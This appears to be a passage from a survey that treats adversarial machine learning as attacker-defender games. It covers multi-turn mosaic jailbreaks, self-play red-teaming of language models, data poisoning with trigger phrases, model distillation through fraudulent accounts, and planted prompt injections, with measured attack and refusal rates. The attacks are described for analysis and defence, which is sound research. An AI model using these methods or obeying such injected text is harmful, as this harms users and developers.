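The same game covers mosaic attacks, in which each request is harmless alone but the answers are harmful together. A defender who sees only the last few prompts can't both stop these attacks and stay helpful. The same final prompts can follow a harmless opening or a dangerous one, and a defender who can't see the opening has to treat both conversations alike. Showing the defender more prompts doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can place the decisive request just before the first prompt the defender sees.

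The defender therefore needs a running record of what matters for safety, which the paper calls a watchman. If harm depends on which of m pieces have already appeared, an exact record needs 2ᵐ possible states. For 20 pieces, that is about a million states, though storing the current one takes only 20 bits.

Learning such a rule from examples can be easy. Suppose there are 100 possible pieces, and an answer becomes unsafe once a particular, unknown combination of them has appeared. By the paper's formula, about 7,400 labelled conversations are enough to learn the rule to within 1 per cent error, with 99 per cent confidence. But this guarantee, like those for simpler classifiers, limits only the average error.

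The chance of harm also grows with the number of turns. If the record wrongly marks a dangerous point as safe with probability at most δ per turn, the chance of harm over N turns is at most Nδ. With δ at 1 per cent and 20 turns, this bound is 20 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent requires a δ of 0.05 per cent, and a more cautious record usually means refusing more honest users.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off by training separate adapters for the two roles in multi-turn conversations. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless requests refused. The attacks came from a model not trained for the game, so they are a mild test.

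| Model and test | Attacks, before | Attacks, after | Refusals, before | Refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, AdvBench | 22.4 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.6, WildJailbreak | 15.4 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4, AdvBench | 69.9 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4, WildJailbreak | 42.1 | 36.2 | 0.1 | 10.6 |

If one conversation in a thousand is malicious, then on the WildJailbreak figures the trained Qwen model wrongly refuses about 650 more requests for each harmful answer it prevents, and the Gemma model about 1,800 more. The Gemma figure is especially rough because the model's refusal rate varied widely between training checkpoints.

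### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Both safety theorems describe an equilibrium but don't show that training will reach one. Wen and colleagues call an exact solution generally intractable for large models and approximate it by alternating best responses, the kind of procedure that made Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter cycle without converging. The test results show that training did not reach an equilibrium. A defender at equilibrium would never give an answer that its judge considers harmful, but their larger model did so in 7.6 per cent of WildJailbreak tests.

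*DACE* (2026) attributes the shortfall to the attacking model settling on a few methods that work and the defending model losing its ability to handle earlier ones. It rewards variety in the attacks and replays old attacks during training, much like Li and Vorobeychik's retraining method. Attacks also vary more when the defender adapts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model that trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30 per cent in self-play. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking model against a varied group of defending models at once.

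When their contest stabilized, Wen and colleagues took this as a sign of equilibrium. The same pattern would appear if the attacking model had stopped finding new attacks, and they acknowledge that the attacks their model explores depend heavily on its initial training and ability. Earlier work also gives reason for caution. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes simulated robots that had become strong through self-play but lost to opponents that played poorly but confused them.

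So in practice, the guarantee for "every prompt" is evidence about the prompts one model tends to write. Majumdar and Chavan's coverage result has the same limit, because it requires every attack to have some minimum chance of discovery. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also find that the attacker has built-in advantages when the defender's budget is limited.

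### What the judge misses

Even at an exact equilibrium, the defending model would be safe only by the judge's standard, because it is not penalized for kinds of harm the judge misses. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacking model sees each reply before writing its next prompt and earns a separate reward for every turn. This feedback shows which prompts worked, but a score for one reply can miss harm that arises only from several replies together. The judge in *Reflections and Fragments* scores the whole conversation as well as each turn.

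Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to train their models and to judge most of their results. On plain requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, the 7B model's rate of harmful answers fell from 25.0 to 1.9 per cent with Qwen3Guard as the judge. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, it fell only from 25.6 to 13.4 per cent. Training with Qwen3Guard can't fully explain this gap, because Liu and colleagues' model, which was trained with WildGuard, showed a similar one, with 4.7 per cent harmful answers according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4 per cent according to GPT-4o. The tests may also have differed in other ways. Both models improved according to both judges, so the gains are probably real but smaller than the main results suggest.

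None of these games reduces the attacker's payoff for each attempt. A success rate of 13 per cent could mean that an attacker needs about eight tries on average, or that 13 per cent of requests always work and the rest never do. To judge whether attacks would be worthwhile, a defender also needs measures of effort, such as the hours that testers spent on Anthropic's safeguard.

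## How far one framework reaches across domains

So far, spammers, loan applicants, malware authors and jailbreakers have each had a separate game, with its own moves and costs. A single framework for all of them has to distinguish what stays the same from what changes. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) made an early attempt with a taxonomy of attacks that also determines which game the attacker and defender play.

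### The taxonomy and its games

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks by three questions. Can the attacker influence the training data? Does the attacker want harmful inputs to get through (a violation of integrity) or harmless ones to be blocked (a violation of availability)? Does the attack aim at one particular input (targeted) or at any of a broad class (indiscriminate)? The answers give eight kinds of attack. The table shows examples for a spam filter, each of which can be targeted or indiscriminate.

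| | Spam gets through | Victims lose legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker influences training** | Send harmless messages made of the same words as a planned spam message | Send spam that contains many ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| **Attacker doesn't influence training** | Reword the spam | Send spam in the victim's name, so that bounces and angry replies bury their real mail |

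A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only uses which words occur treats the two messages as identical. If it learns that the earlier message is harmless, it will deliver the later one.

Whether the attacker can influence training determines the moves in the game. The other two answers determine which errors are expensive for the defender: missed attacks or false positives, on a few inputs or on many. The game for a deployed system has five steps:

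1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns any training set into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing the inputs that the classifier will face.
3. The defender collects training data X and trains the classifier f = H(X).
4. The attacker applies A_E to whatever they know about X and f, which produces the later inputs E.
5. Both sides add up the cost Σ C(x, f(x), y) over all inputs x in E, where y is the correct label.

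In step 2 of the poisoning game, the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T that affects the training data. The other steps are the same, but the attacker now influences the classifier as well as its inputs. Either game can repeat, with both sides remembering earlier rounds.

The cost C depends only on an input, its label and the classifier's decision. It leaves out the attacker's cost of making the attack, which Dalvi and colleagues had already included. It also can't represent model extraction, because copying a model causes no errors. *SoK* (2016), a later survey, lists extraction among the attacks on deployed systems.

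### A template for six contests

A template that fills these gaps needs seven entries: the players, their possible actions, what each player observes, the order of moves, the costs, the payoffs and the time horizon. The next two tables apply it to typical cases.

| Players | Attacker's actions | Defender's actions | Attacker observes | Defender observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spam:** spammer, mail provider | reword, pad or resend messages | filter, retrain | whether test messages arrive | all mail, some users' reports |
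| **Card fraud:** thief, bank | choose shop, amount and device | approve, decline or phone the customer | approval or refusal | the payment, and disputes weeks later |
| **Malware:** author, scanner company | repackage or rewrite the program | scan, update | verdicts from a purchased scanner | files from customers |
| **Poisoned data:** contributor, model developer | add or alter examples | filter, audit, retrain | sometimes the finished model | the data, but not which examples are poisoned |
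| **Model extraction:** copier, provider | choose queries, open accounts | limit, blur or refuse answers | every answer | queries and account details |
| **Prompt injection:** page author, agent's operator | plant instructions | filter text, limit what the agent can do | often nothing, unless the agent obeys | the text, if anyone checks it |

| Contest | Order of moves | Attacker's costs | Attacker's gain | Defender's costs and losses | Time horizon |
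|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spam** | filter first, then in turns | sending, a weaker sales message | sales | annoyed users, lost mail | months |
| **Card fraud** | bank first | stolen card details | goods or cash | refunds, declined customers | until the bank blocks the card |
| **Malware** | scanner first, then in turns | programming, testing | ransom or access | customers' losses, blocked programs | until the next update |
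| **Poisoned data** | either side first, or both at once | producing the data | later errors | a worse model, discarded good data | until retraining |
| **Model extraction** | provider first, then query by query | queries, accounts, training | a cheap copy | lost sales, restricted customers | until a better model appears |
| **Prompt injection** | safeguards, then planted text | almost nothing | data, money or attention | users' losses, refused tasks | as long as the page stays up |

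The mathematics is similar in every row. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes the basic evasion problem as a search for the change δ that minimises

ℓ(f(x + δ), y_T), subject to c(δ) ≤ ε

where y_T is the answer the attacker wants, ℓ measures how far the classifier is from giving it, and c is the cost of the change. A poisoner instead replaces the training set D with D′ to maximise

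U(θ(D′)) − c(D, D′)

where θ(D′) is the model that results from training on D′ and U is its value to the attacker. This is much harder to solve, since the attacker has to predict the result of training for every D′ they consider.

According to Vorobeychik, the cost function differs more between fields than other parts of the framework, often for no good reason. Early security researchers usually measured the total size of a change, while researchers who work on images often limit the largest change to any pixel. Vorobeychik attributes this difference mainly to convention rather than to any analysis of what attackers can do.

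### Poisoning the training data

A poisoner's main resource is control over some of the data. Barreno and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and Li from 1993, which says that no learner can be sure of an error rate below ε if the attacker controls a share of at least ε/(1 + ε). The reasoning is short:

1. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a share ε of inputs, and either could be the correct one.
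2. If the attacker controls a share β of the training data, honest examples from the disputed region make up (1 − β)ε of it.
3. The attacker puts all their examples in the same region, with the opposite labels.
4. If β = (1 − β)ε, both labels are equally common there, so the data give no reason to prefer either classifier. Solving for β gives ε/(1 + ε).

For an error rate of 5 per cent, the attacker needs about 4.8 per cent of the data. Some learners can be much easier to damage. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, tested two attacks on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter. One made the filter unusable when the attacker controlled only 1 per cent of the training messages. The other targeted specific legitimate messages and kept 90 per cent of them from reaching the victim.

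For large language models, the attacker's share of the data may be the wrong measure. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough for an attack to succeed, however large the model and its training set. In a set of a billion documents, that is 0.000025 per cent. This is compatible with Kearns and Li's result if the attack affects only rare inputs, such as prompts that contain a secret trigger phrase, because ε is then tiny. But it changes the economics, because doubling the training set halves the attacker's share without raising the attacker's cost.

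Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed a defender who filters the data before training. The filter removes examples that lie further than a radius θ from the centre of the data. Poisoned examples do more damage the further out they are, so the attacker places them just inside the radius. The defender can shrink the radius, but then also loses more genuine data. The attacker's payoff, which is also the defender's loss, is

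(damage from the poison that survives) + (damage from discarding genuine data)

As in the threshold game, a fixed filter is almost never stable. At equilibrium, the defender picks the radius at random, with probabilities that make the damage from a poisoned example multiplied by its chance of survival the same at every radius the defender might pick.

One test used 4,601 emails and an attacker who controlled 20 per cent of the training data. The defender chose at random between two filters, removing 5.8 per cent of the data with probability 51.2 per cent and 15.7 per cent otherwise. The resulting classifier was 85.6 per cent accurate under attack. Choosing among three filters, which were about equally likely and removed 5.8, 9.4 and 16.3 per cent, raised accuracy to 86.1 per cent. Both mixes were more accurate than every fixed filter tested.

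The difference between the mixes is about seven of the 1,381 test emails, so it could easily be chance. The estimates of damage also look rough. Poison just inside the weakest filter survives about half the time in the first mix and a third of the time in the second. The attacker is therefore indifferent between placing poison there and just inside the strictest filter only if poison at the weakest filter does about twice as much damage in the first mix and three times as much in the second. Yet the strictest filters in the two mixes remove almost the same amount of data.

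Even within poisoning, researchers disagree about the order of moves. Ou and Samavi let both sides choose at the same time. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) assumes that the attacker knows the defender's algorithm and all the clean data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) allows either side to move first, depending on whether the defender is aware of the threat.

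### Copying a model through its answers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic is a competitor with its own interests, but its account describes an attacker who responds quickly to the defender's moves.

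The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a limit high enough for ordinary heavy users might not have slowed the campaigns much. Anthropic also found that new accounts replaced the ones it banned.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, propose giving suspicious accounts less useful answers instead of banning them. Their defence protects models that return a score for each possible answer. These scores help a copier, because they show how close the model came to choosing each alternative. The defender adds random noise to the scores and measures its strength as

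v = σ²/S²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and S is the typical lead of the top answer over the runner-up. A copier can send the same query M times and average the results, which reduces the noise to v/M. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the results does better in the worst case. To reduce the noise from 1 to 0.1, the copier therefore needs at least ten queries per input.

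The defender can also fix the noise for each input, so that repeating a query gives the same scores. The copier then has to find slightly different inputs that the model would score almost the same. This is the same remedy as making a random filter's choice once per account to stop attackers from trying again.

Suppose a hypothetical copier needs a million answers at 1 cent each and would otherwise spend $500,000 on training data. Copying costs $10,000. If the noise forces the copier to query each input ten times, the cost rises to $100,000, and copying is still cheaper. To deter this copier, the defender would have to force more than 50 queries per input. That much noise might make the service useless to a customer the defender flagged by mistake, though a mistaken ban would be worse.

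The real effect on the copier's costs could be smaller, because the proof covers only recovering one input's exact scores. A copier trains on many inputs, so the errors can partly cancel out. Wang and colleagues say that nobody has proved how many queries it takes to copy a whole model. The defence also wouldn't apply to the campaigns Anthropic describes, which collected written answers rather than scores.

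The price of copying a model also depends on what the copier wants from it. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that researchers extracted one layer of some large language models for less than $20. Reproducing a model's abilities through millions of exchanges would cost far more.

### Scarce inspectors

Kim and colleagues propose extending the approach to the oversight of AI development. They use Stackelberg security games, in which a defender has too few guards to protect every target. The defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker studies it and picks a target. For each target, each side has one payoff if it is guarded and another if it isn't. Federal air marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used such games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues say this has saved the US government over $100 million, though that figure doesn't measure how many attacks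 were prevented.

In their proposal, the guards are people or weaker models that check training data or evaluate a model before release. At deployment, the defender instead has a limited number of models to assign to different tasks. Suppose one reviewer can check a model's answers in either medicine or programming, and finds any flaw in the area they check. An attacker who exploits an undetected flaw causes a loss of 6 in medicine or 2 in programming.

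| Reviewer checks | Loss if the attacker chooses medicine | Loss if the attacker chooses programming |
|---|---|---|
| Always medicine | 0 | 2 |
| Always programming | 6 | 0 |
| Each half the time | 3 | 1 |
| Medicine 75%, programming 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last schedule is best against an attacker who knows the probabilities. But many flaws in AI systems are accidents, and Kim and colleagues also use the "attacker" to represent uncertainty about where failures will occur. If the model has one accidental flaw, with an 80 per cent chance that it is in programming, always checking programming reduces the expected loss to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The 75 per cent schedule still loses 1.5. There may be no attacker, but if there is one, a defender who always checks programming would lose 6, so the 75 per cent schedule protects against that larger loss in exchange for an expected loss that is 0.3 higher when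 the flaw is accidental.

The proposal includes no experiments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate and that reviewers make different kinds of mistakes. Unlike an airport, which can list its gates, a developer can't list everything that might go wrong with a model.

### When to release a model

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds a third player, an AI laboratory that decides when to release a model that can find software flaws. It can release the model to everyone at once, give defenders early access for W weeks, or withhold it from both sides. The attacker then races to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender races to find the flaw and write, test and ship a repair. Users take about nine more weeks to install the repair.

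Each step succeeds with a certain probability per week, so its average duration is one divided by that probability. If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks

and the defender needs about

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 weeks on average, longer than the defender needs. The table shows the results for two flaws. Welfare is negative because it measures the defender's losses.

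| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Attack frequency | Defender's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.27 | −13.79 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 0.34 | −13.22 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | −9.47 |

The defender gains little when both sides get better models, but gains a lot from a lead over the attacker. In this example, the laboratory's best choice is to give defenders 24 weeks of early access.

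That figure is much less reliable than the general result. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The weekly probabilities come from a single language model instructed to simulate five different experts. Landolt and colleagues also had no measurement of what delay costs a laboratory, so they picked a value at which the length of the window involves a real trade-off.

The defender's welfare depended most on how quickly it could write and test repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox before Mythos Preview's public release, but the backlog of unrepaired findings from Project Glasswing suggests that many open-source maintainers would gain less from a head start.

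### What carries over

Best-response reasoning works in all these settings. Poisoners place their data just inside the filter for the same reason that spam-sending malware stays just below an alarm threshold. Break-even conditions also apply once the defender finds the right unit of cost. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), for example, studies attackers who edit a downloadable model to remove its refusals. Their utility is the success rate, minus a penalty if the edited model becomes too weak to be useful, minus the cost of the attack.

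Commitment matters in all these settings, but its value varies. In the release game, early access works because the laboratory keeps the model from attackers for the promised time. In Ou and Samavi's zero-sum game, a defender who randomises neither gains nor loses by announcing the probabilities.

Each domain needs its own cost functions and set of possible actions. A spammer's cost depends on the number of words or messages, a copier's on the number of queries and a poisoner's on the number of documents. Success can also mean different things in different domains. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) studies services that recommend the cheapest plan, such as a delivery route, using hidden estimates of costs. A copier who gets every estimate wrong by the same factor still succeeds, because doubling all the costs doesn't change which plan is cheapest.

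Numerical predictions transfer least well between domains. The 17 per cent threshold for hardening an image classifier does not help determine how strictly to filter training data, and Majumdar and Chavan chose the prices in their examples for illustration.

### Attackers who don't want money

Utility can measure things other than money, so the template can also describe attackers who act from conviction or curiosity. They are harder to deter. By the earlier formula, detection deters an attacker once its probability exceeds (r − c)/(r + f). With a reward r of 5, an attack cost c of 1 and a failure cost f of 5, the threshold is 40 per cent. For an activist who doesn't mind getting caught, f is zero and the threshold is 80 per cent. A hobbyist may value a success more when the system is harder to beat. If a stronger defence raises r from 5 to 20 while c stays at 1 and f at 5, the threshold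 rises from 40 to 76 per cent.

Sometimes the defender can remove the attacker's motive. In 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that they damage image generators trained on them. Many of these artists object to developers using their work without permission. A developer who leaves their pictures out of the training data avoids the poison without having to detect it. Many site owners similarly plant prompt injections to keep AI systems away from their pages, and developers can avoid these by keeping their systems off those pages.

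### One attacker or thousands

The framework assumes that the defender can tell who the players are. The 24,000 accounts Anthropic reported looked like separate customers, but according to the company they served three laboratories. A defender who sets a limit for each account treats each one as a separate player, when one player may control many accounts.

Attackers can also compete with each other. Vorobeychik points out that in most models, every applicant who clears a fixed bar gets in, whereas selective colleges have a fixed number of places. Suppose 100 people compete for 50 places, and each can raise their score by 2 points by spending 2 units. If everyone does it, the ranking stays the same and nobody gains. But anyone near the cut-off who refuses may lose a place to someone who doesn't. An applicant's best response therefore depends on the other applicants as well as on the classifier.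 Vorobeychik describes one remedy, in which the defender checks a limited number of applications and penalises false statements, much as the tram operator checks tickets.

### When other people bear the loss

A defender who compares only its own costs and losses will spend too little if its failures harm others. Landolt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the laboratory counts all of the defender's losses as its own. The 24-week window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and costs the laboratory 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. A laboratory that counted less than about a third of the defender's losses would rather release the model immediately than wait 24 weeks, though it might still accept a shorter delay.

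*Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document* (McDaniel, Holz and colleagues, 2021), a report on a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation (DFG), says that users of machine learning lack incentives to invest in making it robust. The template can represent this if it lists outsiders' losses separately from the defender's. Although the template can't make the defender take outsiders' losses into account, a regulator could use it to see how large a fine or liability would have to be to change the defender's choice.

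### Gaming without malice

The formula that finds the easiest way for a spammer to disguise a message also finds the easiest way for a rejected loan applicant to get accepted. Vorobeychik notes that researchers on "algorithmic recourse" solve this problem to tell applicants what to change. Whether a bank should publish those changes or guard against them depends on whether they make the applicant more creditworthy, which the formula doesn't measure. The bank may also care how much applicants spend to qualify, while a mail provider has no reason to care about a spammer's expenses.

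People can also distort training data without wanting the model to fail. Suppose a building sets its heating to the average of three tenants' preferred temperatures, which are 18, 20 and 25 degrees. The average is 21, but the third tenant can raise it to 25 by claiming to want 37. If the building uses the median instead, the setting is 20, and no tenant can bring it closer to their own preference by lying. Vorobeychik describes a similar result for linear regression, a method of fitting a line to data. If the line is chosen to minimise the sum of absolute errors, no group of people who each want an accurate prediction for themselves can gain by misreporting their data together. A defender who knows what people want can therefore remove the reason to lie without identifying the liars. This guarantee does not cover a poisoner who wants the predictions to be wrong.

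### Doubts about a universal attacker

McDaniel and colleagues call the choice of realistic threat models one of the most controversial questions in the field. They doubt that debates about what attackers know or how far attackers can alter an input will produce a "universal attacker model" for evaluating systems. They recommend mapping the possible threats and developing good practice for choosing among them.

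The differences between domains are a reason to doubt that one framework can cover them all. Even for a single kind of attack, whether a defence is judged to work can depend on the resources the attacker is assumed to have. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) found this when it tested one defence against model copying under different limits on the number of queries and distinct prompts.

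The template is compatible with this view because it lists what a defender has to find out about an attacker instead of specifying one. This is close to the mapping that McDaniel and colleagues recommend. A mail provider and a model developer can both use the template and reach opposite conclusions about secrecy or randomisation.

This flexibility makes the framework hard to test. Anyone can explain an attack afterwards by choosing a utility that makes it look rational, so a good fit is no evidence that the framework is right. It can be tested only if someone sets the costs and payoffs beforehand and predicts what attackers will do, for example that model copying will fall once each answer costs more than a certain amount. None of the poisoning, extraction, inspection and release models described here has passed such a test against real attackers.
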